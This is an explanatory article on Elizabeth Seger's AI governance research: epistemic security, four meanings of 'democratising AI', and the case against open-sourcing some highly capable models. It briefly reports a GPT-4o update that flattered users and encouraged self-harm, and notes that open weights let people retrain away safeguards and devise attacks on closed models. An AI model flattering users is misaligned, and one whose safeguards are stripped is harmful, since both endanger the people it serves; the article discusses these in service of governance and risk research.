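# Elizabeth Seger on open-sourcing advanced AI models and democratising AI

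## Who is Elizabeth Seger, and what is epistemic security?

Elizabeth Seger is a researcher in AI governance, the study of how governments, companies and the public should steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. In 2023 she led two papers on how widely developers should share AI. One distinguishes the different meanings of "democratising AI", and the other argues that some future models may be too dangerous to release for anyone to download. She has worked longest on epistemic security, a society's ability to protect the processes that supply it with reliable information.

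### Career

Seger has a BSc in bioethics from the University of California, Los Angeles, according to the podcast Futurized, and completed a doctorate in the philosophy of science at Cambridge in 2022. Her thesis was about trust in AI for health care, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Elizabeth Seger* profile. While a doctoral student, she led a project on epistemic security at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER).

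She then joined the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation that was based in Oxford at the time. There she ran research streams on AI democratisation, epistemic security and the sharing of AI models, according to Battle of Ideas' *Dr Elizabeth Seger* page. By February 2024 she was director of the digital policy hub at Demos, a cross-party think tank in London. She is now a senior policy advisor at the Tony Blair Institute, where she works on democratic resilience, cyber-security and open-source policy.

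Her last move, from Demos to the Tony Blair Institute, seems to date from the first half of 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of AI risks published in February, still lists her under Demos, as do several outdated profiles. The OECD's newer *Elizabeth Seger* profile, which includes a post she co-wrote in May 2026, lists her at the Tony Blair Institute.

### The 2020 study

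In *Exploring epistemic security*, a December 2022 magazine article, Seger explains that epistemic security keeps knowledge safe, much as financial security keeps money safe. *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin, Pearson and colleagues, 2020) formally defines the idea in terms of four processes: producing reliable information, distributing it, acquiring it and assessing it. A society is epistemically secure if it can dependably protect all four from threats. Problems with the later processes can leave the public misinformed even if a laboratory does sound work and a newspaper reports it accurately, because the report may never reach them or they may be unable to tell it from a fabrication.

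Seger wrote the report with Shahar Avin, Gavin Pearson, Mark Briers, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Helena Bacon. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, published it. The evidence came from workshops that CSER ran with the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. CSER's *Tackling misinformation during crisis* lists the six crises that participants invented: a global health crisis, a character assassination, a state fake-news campaign, an economic collapse, a xenophobic ethnic cleansing, and "epistemic babble", in which the public can no longer tell truth from fiction. For each crisis, participants mapped who acts on whom, with adversaries in red, the groups trying to contain the crisis in blue, the public in green, and possible points of intervention in yellow. They also worked through events from the adversary's side, which security planners call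 red-teaming.

The same weaknesses appeared repeatedly on the maps. Adversaries and people who make honest mistakes can spread falsehoods further than they once could. There is more information than people can pay attention to, and publishers sacrifice accuracy to attract readers. Insular communities form quickly online and reject anything that challenges them. Recommendation algorithms and text generators make it harder to judge whether a source is trustworthy.

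Seger's 2022 article adds that people who are short of time judge a claim by shortcuts, such as whether their friends or many other people believe it. These shortcuts usually work well, but they are easy to exploit. A network of automated accounts can make a fringe opinion look common, and a deepfake (a synthetic video or recording of a real person) can make someone the audience trusts appear to share it. Because deepfakes exist, anyone can also dismiss a genuine recording as fake. Seger mentions Gabon, where a claim that a video was faked helped to justify a coup.

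Some of the report's seven recommendations are about information itself. Governments should deter the spread of falsehoods, help people recognise trustworthy sources, make reliable information more prominent, and watch for hostile activity in tense periods. CSER's examples are fairly interventionist: penalties for knowingly spreading false information, fines for outlets that skip minimum fact-checking, and certificates for outlets that have taken all practicable steps to report truthfully. The remaining recommendations, which concern expertise, are to do more mapping and red-teaming, build working relationships with specialists before a crisis starts, and set up permanent research groups. Seger and colleagues warn against listing threats and devising a narrow fix for each, because fixing one weakness can make another worse.

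Seger (2023), in *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk), gives a different reason for taking the subject seriously. She argues that a society needs a certain level of epistemic security to prepare for and respond to the risks it faces. If that threshold is rising, a society's information system could stay as sound as before and still become inadequate. The argument doesn't depend on today's information environment being especially bad, or on threats getting much worse. This makes it more careful than the familiar complaint that truth is in decline, and figures showing stable public trust would not refute it. It does assume that coming crises will demand more of public coordination than past ones did.

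Other researchers have adopted the 2020 definition. *Below the Surface* (2026), for example, uses it to describe attacks on science, such as disinformation campaigns about vaccines and burdensome freedom-of-information requests.

### Epistemic security at Demos

Demos turned the concept into a programme for the British government. Demos' *Epistemic security 2029* (2025) treats information as a supply chain and names four weak points in the UK's: the mass digitisation of communication, weakened news organisations, a heightened risk of foreign influence, and gaps in regulation. The catalogue entries APO's *Hannah Perry* and APO's *Jamie Hancock* credit those two researchers with the paper, which appeared while Seger worked on digital policy at Demos. It makes five recommendations:

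- a fresh analysis of current and future threats;
- clearer responsibility within government for epistemic security;
- new and renewed regulation;
- media policy that promotes democratically important information;
- safer elections, through a mechanism for calling out suspected foreign influence, better protection of candidates from online threats, and limits on political advertising.

Parallel Parliament's *Defending Democracy Taskforce* (2025) reproduces a parliamentary question about an earlier edition of the paper, from November 2024, and the reply of the minister Dan Jarvis in June 2025. Jarvis committed the government to little. He pointed to existing measures such as the Online Safety Act and said officials had contacted Demos to learn more.

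Before that paper, in April 2024, Demos published an open letter asking UK parties to adopt a code of practice on generative AI ahead of the general election. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy (2024), one of the signatories, repeated the call in May. Under the code, parties would promise to label any non-trivial use of AI and not to use it to produce materially misleading content, meaning content that could lead citizens to believe something invented is real.

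The evidence from that year is less alarming than the fears behind the code. The Alan Turing Institute told Parliament that networks linked to the Russian government had spread xenophobic AI-generated images on Facebook, and that domestic users had made deepfakes to mock politicians. But the Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) studied the year's elections and found no concrete evidence that AI had changed a result, according to Digital Watch's *AI threats to democracy spark concern in new report*. CETaS was concerned about the effect on voters' trust.

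Demos has continued this work. In polling that Cooke (2026) reported for *The Independent*, 16 per cent of people said they had come across political deepfakes more than five times in the period before the May 2026 local elections. The true figure could be higher or lower, since people miss good fakes and mistake real footage for fake. The Electoral Commission has begun a pilot to detect deepfakes directly, which should eventually give a more reliable count.

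### How a false report becomes a bank run

Seger returned to invented crises in January 2026 with *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (Seger, Stockwell, Calnan and colleagues, 2026). The report draws on workshops that Demos and CETaS held in September 2025, where 30 experts from industry, academia and government built and analysed four scenarios. One begins with a far-right chemical attack and deepfakes that make a minority community appear responsible. In another, corrupted digital records cripple the legal system, and in a third, a foreign technology power uses its control of digital infrastructure as leverage over the country. The fourth is a run on British banks, which Seger (2026) describes in detail in *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security*.

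Banks suit the purpose unusually well. A bank lends out most of its depositors' money, so even a solvent bank cannot repay everyone on the same day, and each depositor has a reason to withdraw early if others seem likely to. Unlike in most emergencies, a false report of a bank run can therefore create the danger it describes if enough people believe it.

1. Hostile states wear down confidence in British financial institutions over time, with troll accounts, targeted disinformation and reporting that exaggerates but stays plausible. The ground is favourable: living costs are high, and only 43 per cent of Britons believe the government is trustworthy.
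2. Small thefts from bank accounts come to light. The thefts are real, but propagandists present them as evidence of a cover-up. Official reassurance then stops working, because reassurance is exactly what people expect from a cover-up.
3. Panic spreads through social media and messaging apps, and deepfakes of trusted financial figures add to it. Fraudsters already use this technique. One person put £76,000 into a non-existent fund after fake videos of Martin Lewis, a well-known British money adviser.
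4. Customers rush to withdraw and transfer money, and digital banking systems, some of them old, buckle under the load. People who cannot open their banking app now have first-hand evidence that something is wrong.
5. One bank needs emergency support from the Treasury. The public takes the rescue as confirmation that the whole system is collapsing.

Much of what people learn along the way is true. The thefts happened, the apps failed, and a bank needed help. The story connecting these facts is mainly what's false, so checking claims one at a time would catch little of the falsehood. The panic also caused several of these facts, so the longer the run lasts, the better the evidence for it looks.

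Seger cites a precedent from 2019, when false rumours on WhatsApp that Metro Bank was in trouble prompted withdrawals, although the bank was solvent. The rumours had some basis in the bank's falling share price. The episode supports the early links of the chain quite well, but it is weaker support for the later ones, since trouble at one bank did not bring down the financial system.

A lack of information can have a similar effect. According to Seger, slow official reporting of a violent attack before the Southport riots of 2024 left a gap that invented stories about the perpetrator's identity filled. Unrest against Muslim and migrant communities followed.

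When the experts tried out interventions on their maps, no single one was enough. Seven areas came up in all four scenarios: local and regional news, media literacy, ways to verify where content comes from, cyber-security, AI risk management, crisis protocols for online platforms, and government planning that treats information failures as emergencies in their own right. The list focuses less on penalties for speakers than the 2020 examples did, and more on the condition of the system around them.

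### What the scenarios can show

A scenario can show that a chain of events is coherent and where someone might interrupt it, but it doesn't show how likely the chain is, and vivid detail can make it seem likelier than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first of the five steps above had an even chance of happening, and each later step had an even chance of following the one before. Each step would seem plausible on its own, but the whole sequence would happen only about once in 32 tries. Seger argues that the only reason the bank run has not happened is that the right factors have not yet aligned. The same is true of nearly every disaster that has not happened, so her argument does little to show how probable this one is.

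She also says that earlier exercises anticipated communication failures during COVID-19 and dynamics like those in Southport. This is some evidence that the method is useful, but the article gives no dates or probabilities for the earlier scenarios, and without them nobody can weigh the correct predictions against the wrong ones.

Carpenter (2025), a Harvard political scientist who studied how to reason about extreme AI risks, sees real value in "thick" catastrophic narratives, which are rich in detail about causes and remedies. The bank scenario is a good example. He also recommends keeping the people who imagine disasters independent of those who judge how seriously to take them, but at the Demos workshops the same group did both. Carpenter argues that even a well-run process leaves deep ambiguity about rare events.

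*The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) argues that the field still needs working metrics for epistemic security. It proposes some candidates, including the share of widely seen media that carries verifiable information about its origin, and the time a community takes to agree on whether something is authentic. Until someone collects these figures, it will be hard to tell whether the UK is becoming more or less secure in Seger's sense, or which of the seven areas deserves funding first.

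### Objections to the concept

Published criticism mostly concerns the broader habit of treating information as a security matter. Ördén (2022) observes that policymakers who call misinformation a security issue often cannot say what security means in that context. In *Epistemic Security and the Monopoly on Knowledge*, Bartoszewicz (2024) is also suspicious of this habit, because factions have long used national security to justify whatever policies they favoured. Seger's definition partly addresses Ördén's objection because it specifies what needs protecting. It does less to address Bartoszewicz's, since a government could adopt the definition and still decide for itself which information counts as reliable.

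Turner (2024) makes that point most forcefully in *Epistemic Coercion*. He objects to a notion of harm so broad that it includes beliefs themselves, and to the implication that someone ought to suppress such beliefs. The 2020 proposals for fines and certificates are open to this objection, because an official body would have to decide what counts as adequate fact-checking. Seger and colleagues saw the difficulty, and wrote that judgements about reliability usually benefit from the input of diverse communities. This advice is sensible, but it does not settle who decides when those communities disagree.

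The most constructive critic is probably Buzzell (2023), whose dissertation, *The Ethics of Cognitive Security*, examines a related concept. Buzzell largely dismisses the charge that defending the public against hostile information is objectionably paternalist. He sees a practical problem instead, because hostile campaigns work by encouraging distrust that is hard to tell apart from legitimate scepticism and ordinary disagreement. He would rather think of information as an ecosystem, work out what makes it healthy, and treat root causes instead of filtering out bad content after the fact. Seger's later work has moved some way towards this position. Reviving local newspapers, for example, addresses a root cause without requiring an official ruling on which claims are true.

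### Basic technical terms

Seger's work on openness relies on a few technical terms. A foundation model is a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks, such as a large language model. Its weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model to change what it does. An API (application programming interface) lets outsiders send requests to a model on the developer's computers and receive its outputs without getting its weights. In 2023, Seger and her co-authors used "open-source" for a release in which the developer makes at least the model's architecture (its design) and trained weights free for anyone to download, whatever the licence. Many people now call this an open-weight release.

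## What does it mean to democratise AI?

Many technology companies say they are "democratising AI", but they mean different things by it. In *Democratising AI* (2023), Elizabeth Seger, Aviv Ovadya, Ben Garfinkel, Divya Siddarth and Allan Dafoe distinguish four meanings: helping more people use AI, helping more people develop it, spreading its profits, and spreading influence over decisions about it.

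The paper grew out of Seger's frustration with people who said they had democratised a model by open-sourcing it. She described this frustration in November 2023 on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast about research on AI risk. She thought some companies used "democratise" to mean little more than "use our product". People in Western democracies tend to treat democracy as a stand-in for everything good, so the word makes a product sound good whatever the company means by it.

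### The four meanings

Democratising use means making AI cheaper and easier for ordinary people to use. Developers can lower prices, design simpler interfaces and help customers fit AI into their work. Microsoft's stated plan to put AI into every application is an example. Wider use can help people who live far from a doctor get medical advice and people with little formal education write complaints. Developers also learn how people use and misuse their products. Where misuse is a worry, Seger and colleagues suggest staged release, in which a developer releases increasingly powerful versions and studies how people use each one before releasing the next.

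Democratising development means helping more people design and build AI. Supporters hope for faster innovation, more outside scrutiny, and products that suit a wider range of people. Stability AI gave that last reason for open-sourcing its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Emad Mostaque, then its chief executive, said nobody knew what was best for people in Vietnam "besides the Vietnamese". Developers and governments can also help by providing computing power, training, and tools that let people build models without writing code. Organising contributors helps too. With French government funding, the start-up Hugging Face coordinated more than 1,000 volunteers to build BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages.

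The third meaning is sharing AI's profits more widely. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said it would be a failure if most of AI's value went to a handful of companies on the US West Coast. Sharing profits could narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, support people who lose their jobs to automation, and compensate those whose writing and art trained the models. The paper discusses philanthropy, taxation, a universal basic income, and licensed datasets that pay creators. It also describes a "windfall clause", under which a company binds itself to donate part of its profits in any year when they exceed a set share of world output, such as 1 per cent. One per cent is now more than $1 trillion, so the clause would not apply to the profits AI companies make today.

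In her blog post *What Do We Mean When We Talk About "AI Democratisation"?*, Seger called this third category "benefits". Filan's example on AXRP shows why the change to "profits" matters. If everyone in the world paid $100 a year for GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and got a lot of useful work out of it, the benefits would be spread widely but all the profit would go to GitHub. Seger explained that "benefits" overlapped too much with the other categories, since people also want wider use and development for the benefits they bring. The new label is clearer, but it fits some of the paper's quotations less well, since Scott spoke of "value" and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind spoke of "benefits".

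Democratising governance means giving more people influence over whether, how and by whom AI is used, developed and shared. One aim is to stop a single company from making a reckless decision under competitive pressure. Seger and colleagues compare this danger to the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which they attribute largely to cost-cutting by BP. They also want a fairer distribution of harms and benefits, and a way to handle questions on which cultures differ, such as how much risk is acceptable. A good process should produce legitimacy, so that people accept the decision as fair and well considered even if they would have chosen differently. Meta has tried democratising governance by putting some difficult policy questions to members of the public, first in pilots and then in a near-global exercise.

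### Why governance comes first

The first three meanings are about access, which can help or harm. Seger and colleagues argue that the value of access depends on whether it serves the interests and values of the people it affects. Democratic societies often decide that it does not, which is why they restrict some medicines and regulate laboratories that handle dangerous materials. A society that fairly decides to restrict an AI model is therefore acting democratically, even though fewer people can use or build on the model. Seger and colleagues recommend that speakers who only mean "available to everyone" use a plainer phrase, such as "broad accessibility".

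Suppose a company wants to publish the weights of a powerful model, but a representative group of citizens hears the evidence and votes against it. The vote makes only the governance of AI more democratic. Development becomes less democratic because outsiders cannot modify the model, and profits may become more concentrated because smaller firms lose a free model to build on. Use is restricted less, since the company can still offer the model through an API. On Seger's view, a company that published the weights anyway, in the name of democratising AI, would be overruling the public.

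If the citizens voted for release instead, the four aims would mostly be compatible. A vote can also frustrate aims other than development. On AXRP, Seger mentioned that a public might vote against taxing large companies to redistribute their profits.

Mostaque justified Stability AI's decision to open-source Stable Diffusion by saying he did not want "a centralised, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world". But as Seger points out, one unelected company decided on everyone's behalf to release a tool that people could easily modify to make damaging fake images of real people. The release gave other developers more power over the model, but the public had no say in the decision.

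Even if people vote against releasing a model, it may become available anyway, and Seger and colleagues give two examples of restrictions that failed. Google researchers withheld the code for an image-generation technique because of possible misuse, and one person reproduced it on Stable Diffusion within 11 days. Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA language model only to approved researchers, and someone leaked them a week later. It is also unclear whose votes should count, because people anywhere can download an open model. A national vote in favour of release would expose people in other countries to the model's risks without giving them a say.

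Filan objected that "democratisation" often suggests equality more than voting, and that the two can conflict, since a majority can vote away a minority's rights. He asked why the value of wider access should then come from democratic decision-making. Seger replied that what matters is how well decisions serve the people they affect, and that there are many ways to achieve this; deciding how to distribute water bottles, for example, doesn't require a global panel.

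This answer is reasonable, but it weakens the claim that governance is the source of the other three meanings' value. If what matters is serving people's interests, a vote is only one way to find out what those interests are, and it can give the wrong answer. Wider access could also be good without any vote. An earlier version of the paper said that wider use and development "alone, holds no moral value", but Seger and colleagues had already removed the phrase by August 2023. The final version says only that wider access is not inherently good, which is easier to defend.

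### How far does open-sourcing help?

Later in 2023, Seger and a larger group of co-authors used the same four categories in their report on open-sourcing highly capable models. They concluded that open-sourcing does the most to democratise AI development and the least to democratise AI governance, but did not rank the other two categories.

| Meaning | What open-sourcing adds | What limits the effect |
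|---|---|---|
| Use | Developers can adapt a model to more needs | Most people still need a simple interface |
| Development | Outsiders can examine, modify and learn from a model | Few outsiders have the money, computing power, data and staff for cutting-edge work |
| Profits | Users need not pay the original developer, and rivals can build competing products | The original developer can absorb outsiders' improvements into its own products |
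| Governance | Other developers gain some influence | The wider public gains little |

The report adds that open-source developers are fairly similar in wealth, culture, gender and location, so giving them power is different from giving it to the public. A large company can also gain influence by releasing a model, because outsiders improve it for free and become potential recruits who already know its tools.

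Both 2023 papers use drug discovery to show that people can benefit from AI without access to it. Few people other than pharmaceutical researchers would gain much from running an AI drug-discovery tool, but someone could misuse it to find new toxins. A designated organisation could run the tool under controls and make the resulting medicines available to anyone who needs them. The example works well for a specialised tool but less well for a general-purpose language model, because much of that model's benefit comes from people using it themselves, for purposes that no designated organisation would think of.

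### Ways to involve the public

In the open-sourcing report, Seger and colleagues therefore look for more direct ways to share control. One of the cheapest is an online platform such as Pol.is, where people vote on short statements written by other participants and software maps where they agree. This can collect many opinions quickly, but the participants are self-selected, so Seger and colleagues warn that the results may have only a weak claim to democratic legitimacy.

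Citizens' assemblies address this problem. Organisers choose members by stratified lottery, so that the group resembles the affected population in characteristics such as age and region. The members hear from experts and interested parties, discuss the question and make recommendations. In principle, an assembly could draw its members from the whole world, which would help with decisions that affect people in many countries.

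The report also suggests changing how AI companies are run. A company could appoint an oversight board by lottery, or a group chosen by lottery could elect the board from nominees, perhaps proposed by officials such as state governors. A stronger option is a "golden share", a single share that can outvote all the others. A trust set up for a public purpose would hold it, and a committee chosen by lottery or elected by stakeholders would run the trust. This would let the public's representatives block a decision that the other shareholders wanted, which an ordinary consultation would not.

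Finally, elected governments can regulate AI, for example by requiring companies to get authorisation before releasing large models and by setting up committees to decide which researchers may study them. The report recommends consulting developers, open-source communities, academics and civil society on such rules, partly to stop the AI industry from shaping them to suit itself.

Companies have mostly experimented with the gentler methods. In 2023 OpenAI funded ten teams to design ways for the public to take part in decisions about generative AI. Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, which Siddarth runs with Saffron Huang, to ask the public about the written principles that guide its models. Seger welcomed both on AXRP as signs that companies were beginning to use "democratisation" in the governance sense.

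Later assessments are less enthusiastic. In *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, Moats and Ganguly (2025) reviewed OpenAI's programme, interviewed some of the teams and drew on their own participation exercises. They found that the projects shared several largely unstated assumptions, and they encourage other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry. *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short* criticises advocates who treat democratic governance as a cure-all without specifying clear mechanisms or authority.

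Authority is probably the more serious problem. A company that runs a consultation usually chooses the question and can ignore the answer. Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) argue in *Beyond Participatory AI* that real control would require, for instance, the ability to refuse a system altogether, which people often lack. A public vote against releasing a model would need that power. Asking people which values a chatbot should follow is useful, but the company still decides whether to build and release it.

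### Himmelreich's objections

The philosopher Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, opposes calls for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. He argues that participation takes so many resources that it creates its own injustices, and that it duplicates existing government. He also argues that it creates new moral problems and is the wrong remedy for the injustices that motivate it.

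Himmelreich also argues that AI does not need this kind of democratic approval. As Maas and Moreno Inglés reconstruct the argument, the heavy burden of participation is justified when something coerces people, pervades their lives or draws them into a system of cooperation. Himmelreich thinks that AI itself does none of these things, though the institutions that use it may. On AXRP, Filan gave the example that when police use facial recognition, the police need democratic control rather than the software.

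Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that AI does coerce people in a broad sense, because medicine, finance and the courts increasingly depend on it and nobody can opt out. This stretches the idea of coercion a long way, since the same is true of electricity. Their better reply is that designers have to make choices, such as what counts as a "fair" system, that affect people wherever an institution adopts the system.

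On AXRP, Seger largely accepted the point about institutions. She said that deciding how the police may use AI is already a question of AI governance, so she and Himmelreich might be using the same words differently. Open release is a harder case for Himmelreich than police use, because once anyone can download a model, no single institution is responsible for how it is used. The victim of a faked image, for example, may be unable to hold the person who made it to account. The public may therefore have no control after the decision to release the model.

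Himmelreich could answer that legislatures and regulators should make that decision. He would pursue democratic control of AI by making the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. Since Seger also supports regulation by elected governments, the two mainly disagree about how much direct participation would add.

Seger also conceded the point about cost. She would save intensive processes for decisions with large effects, and for questions the public can reasonably answer, such as how much risk is acceptable or which values AI should follow. She would not ask the public to define a high-risk system when experts were struggling to do so. She also agreed that democratic governance is not inherently good, because the burden of a full process can far outweigh its benefits. These limits are sensible, but they complicate the vote on releasing a model, because the citizens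 deciding how much risk to tolerate would depend on experts to tell them how much risk the model posed.

*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (2025) shares Himmelreich's concern about cost and favours indirect democratic oversight, though it suggests that AI might make public deliberation easier. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) respond to eight common sceptical arguments in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*. They accept that democratisation may have drawbacks but think these arguments rest on misconceptions.

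When Filan asked which interventions she favoured, Seger said that her expertise "drops off" here. She referred him to the Collective Intelligence Project and to Ovadya, who had drafted most of the paper's section on participation methods. Her answer leaves a significant gap in her argument, because the choice of process can change the result. An online platform might attract mostly software developers who favour releasing a model, while a citizens' assembly that had spent several days hearing about the risks might vote against release.

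## When does Seger think a model should not be open-sourced?

Seger thinks a developer should keep a model's weights private, at least at first, if the model could cause extreme harm and the benefits of publishing them don't outweigh that risk. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger, Dreksler and colleagues argue that some models likely to appear soon could meet this condition. According to a note on the report's first page, its 22 authors do not all endorse every claim, and Seger said on AXRP that this included her.

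Seger's argument against open-sourcing applies to few models. She and her colleagues think open-sourcing has so far brought large net benefits, both for ordinary software and for most AI. They are concerned about "highly capable" foundation models, which perform a broad range of cognitive tasks, often as well as a human or better. They avoid the word "frontier" because a dangerous model is still dangerous after better models overtake it.

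### The risk argument

Seger and colleagues use "extreme risks" to mean risks of significant physical harm or disruption to key functions of society. One scale they cite is tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They worry most about models that could help people make biological or chemical weapons, or attack infrastructure such as electricity grids. They thought the models of 2023 probably did not pose risks this extreme, but they saw early signs of them. Anthropic had reported that a model without safeguards could help someone misuse biology more than the internet alone could. It thought the effect was probably small at the time but could become serious within two or three years.

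People can misuse closed models too, but one argument that open release is worse is that nobody can reverse it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), which Seger co-wrote, compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it has published the model's weights and people download them more than three million times a month.

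Releasing a model's weights also lets people remove its safeguards. The developer of a closed model can filter its inputs and outputs and monitor customers who fine-tune it. Anyone with the weights can run the model without those filters and retrain it unobserved, which may restore abilities the developer removed or add new ones. Adding abilities is harder because it takes suitable data and some skill. Open models can also help people attack closed ones. Researchers have used open models to devise attacks that also worked on GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude.

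Most people who build on an open model mean no harm, but they inherit its flaws. A bias or security weakness in one foundation model can turn up in many products, including kinds the original developer never considered. If the developer publishes a fix, everyone who built on the model has to install it, and some have a reason not to, because a safety update often takes away something the model could do, whereas ordinary software updates usually improve the product for the user. Someone who makes nude art with an image generator, for example, may be unable to do so after updating. This is plausible, but Seger said on AXRP that she did not know how often people turn down such updates.

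### Building a model and running one

Seger and colleagues show that the high cost of training a highly capable model doesn't limit misuse, because running the finished model costs far less. Their example is Llama-2-70B, the largest of the Llama 2 models that Meta released in 2023. Meta reported that training took 1,720,320 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one specialised chip running for an hour. At $1 to $2 per GPU-hour, the computing cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million. The finished model fits on two chips, which anyone can rent for about $2 an hour each, so it costs about $4 an hour to run.

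Even the lower training figure would pay for 430,000 hours, or 49 years, of continuous use. Cost therefore limits who can build a model far more than who can misuse one. Large-scale misuse, such as flooding a platform with propaganda, would need much more computing power, but a hacker looking for one critical weakness in a power grid might need only a few good answers from the model.

The cost of matching an existing model also falls quickly. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, cost at least $4.6 million, but by September 2022 a developer could in theory have trained an equally powerful model for $450,000. At that rate, withholding a model mostly delays access to its capabilities, because many others will soon be able to build an equivalent. This fits the report's advice to hold back some models "at least initially", provided that society uses the delay to prepare.

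### The offence-defence balance

Supporters of open-sourcing reply that publication helps defenders as well as attackers. The offence-defence balance describes which side gains more, and Seger and colleagues analyse it using five factors from *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020). That paper followed a dispute over GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 for fear of misuse. Critics of the delay drew on arguments from computer security, where researchers routinely publish the flaws they find, usually after warning the software's maker. The five factors suggest why those arguments may not apply to AI.

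| Factor | A flaw in ordinary software | A highly capable AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Would people get the knowledge anyway? | Often, because flaws are plentiful and fairly easy to find | Few attackers could train such a model themselves |
| Can they use it? | It varies, but ready-made attack code takes little skill | Weights let people use a model they could not have built |
| How many more people will work on defences? | Many programmers can help | Outsiders can help, but the work takes scarce skills and computing power |
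| Do effective solutions exist? | A patch often takes only weeks and fully fixes the flaw | Fixes are often slow and partial |
| How easily do solutions spread? | Automatic updates can deliver them | Users must choose to update, and society may have to change its habits |

The difference is probably greatest for the last two factors. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is too useful to give up. In some fields there is hardly any defence that publication could improve. Publishing a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge, for instance, does not help anyone build a better bunker against nuclear attack.

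Shevlane and Dafoe say researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make about publishing. They reject the argument, which researchers often make, that publishing does no harm because somebody else would soon publish the same thing. Their approach is a good way to design a common rule, but it is less help to a single developer whose rivals are about to publish anyway, since holding back alone would protect few people.

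The evidence that attackers gain an advantage is weaker than the table may suggest. Shevlane and Dafoe concluded only tentatively that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. Seger and colleagues credit them with the broader claim that the balance will probably tilt towards attackers as models become more capable. This may be true, but Shevlane and Dafoe's 2020 paper mainly compares AI with other fields and does not establish such a trend. AI also differs less from software in practice, because users of open-source software often fail to install patches, as Seger and colleagues note.

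Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave benefits unrelated to security, such as economic growth and scientific progress, out of their analysis, so even a clear advantage to attackers would not settle whether to publish.

### Can other methods replace open release?

Seger and colleagues therefore ask how many of the benefits of open-sourcing could be achieved by safer methods. The main benefits they consider are spreading control over AI, outside evaluation and faster progress.

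Open weights do little to help people find simple bugs, such as interface faults, because users can find and report those through an ordinary product. Access to the weights is more useful for finding unexpected behaviour. Some abilities appear only after fine-tuning, or when someone connects a model to other software, and testers need deep access to look for them.

Developers can give auditors that access before release. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities in this way, though mostly without the weights. Seger and colleagues warn that auditing methods are immature and that developers who choose their own auditors can choose friendly ones. Safety bounties pay members of the public to report new failures. An early OpenAI trial with ChatGPT drew more than 1,500 entries for $20,000 in prizes, but the entries seemed to reveal little that the company's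 own testers had missed.

Researchers who need to modify a model could use a research API, which would let vetted people fine-tune and inspect it more freely than ordinary customers can. Nobody had fully developed one in 2023, and the developer would still control what researchers could study. With gated download, approved researchers get the weights and run the model on their own machines. This gives them more freedom, but a single leak can make the weights available to anyone, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model.

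Staged release helps a developer decide whether to open-source a model at all. If the developer has to keep adding safeguards between stages, open release would probably lead to misuse, because users could remove those safeguards. But staged release also makes people wait longer for the benefits, and less careful rivals can take customers in the meantime. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) similarly recommends that developers publish weights only after a closed or structured release has run for long enough without substantial harm.

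Open weights contribute most to progress in new applications, because developers can adapt a model and test it thoroughly inside their own products. Reviewed plug-ins and gated downloads could provide some of the same benefit. Open weights do less to advance the most capable models, because few outsiders have the resources for that work. Seger and colleagues would count faster advances in capability as a benefit only if useful progress outpaced the added risk.

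Safety research is harder to judge because different kinds need different levels of access. Researchers who measure how a model behaves can often work through an API, while those who try to change its behaviour need to fine-tune it. Interpretability researchers, who study a model's internal workings, need nearly full access. Seger and colleagues thought open access to the largest models would not yet help interpretability much, because its techniques did not work at that scale. On AXRP, Filan partly disagreed, saying that researchers may want to know what changes as models grow, which requires studying large ones.

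Seger and colleagues want a committee drawn from several groups to choose which researchers get access, because companies would tend to favour people whose work served the companies' interests. Seger compared this committee to the organisations that award research grants.

### The five recommendations

Seger and colleagues make five recommendations:

1. Developers and governments should accept that some highly capable models will be too risky to open-source, at least until defences improve.
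2. Developers should assess the risks rigorously before release, including the ways people could alter the model to misuse it.
3. Developers should work out what they want open-sourcing to achieve, and consider less risky ways to achieve it.
4. Developers, standards bodies and open-source communities should agree on detailed standards for when to release each component of a model.
5. Governments should oversee open models and enforce safety measures where the stakes are high enough.

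To follow the second recommendation, a developer would need testers to fine-tune the model themselves as well as test the finished product. Leaving a dangerous ability out of a model may also be safer than blocking it. Users could easily disable the safety filter in the first version of Stable Diffusion, so Stability AI removed inappropriate images from a later version's training data.

The fourth depends on knowing what people can do with each combination of weights, code and data, which nobody had worked out in enough detail. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found that the industry still had no common standard for deciding when to publish weights.

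Governments could enforce safety measures through liability or regulation. Liability is more flexible, but courts act only after the harm and may struggle to assign blame when a criminal misuses somebody else's model. Regulation can stop a release in advance, but complying with it costs more. Seger and colleagues also warn that companies might use safety as an excuse to hold back competitors.

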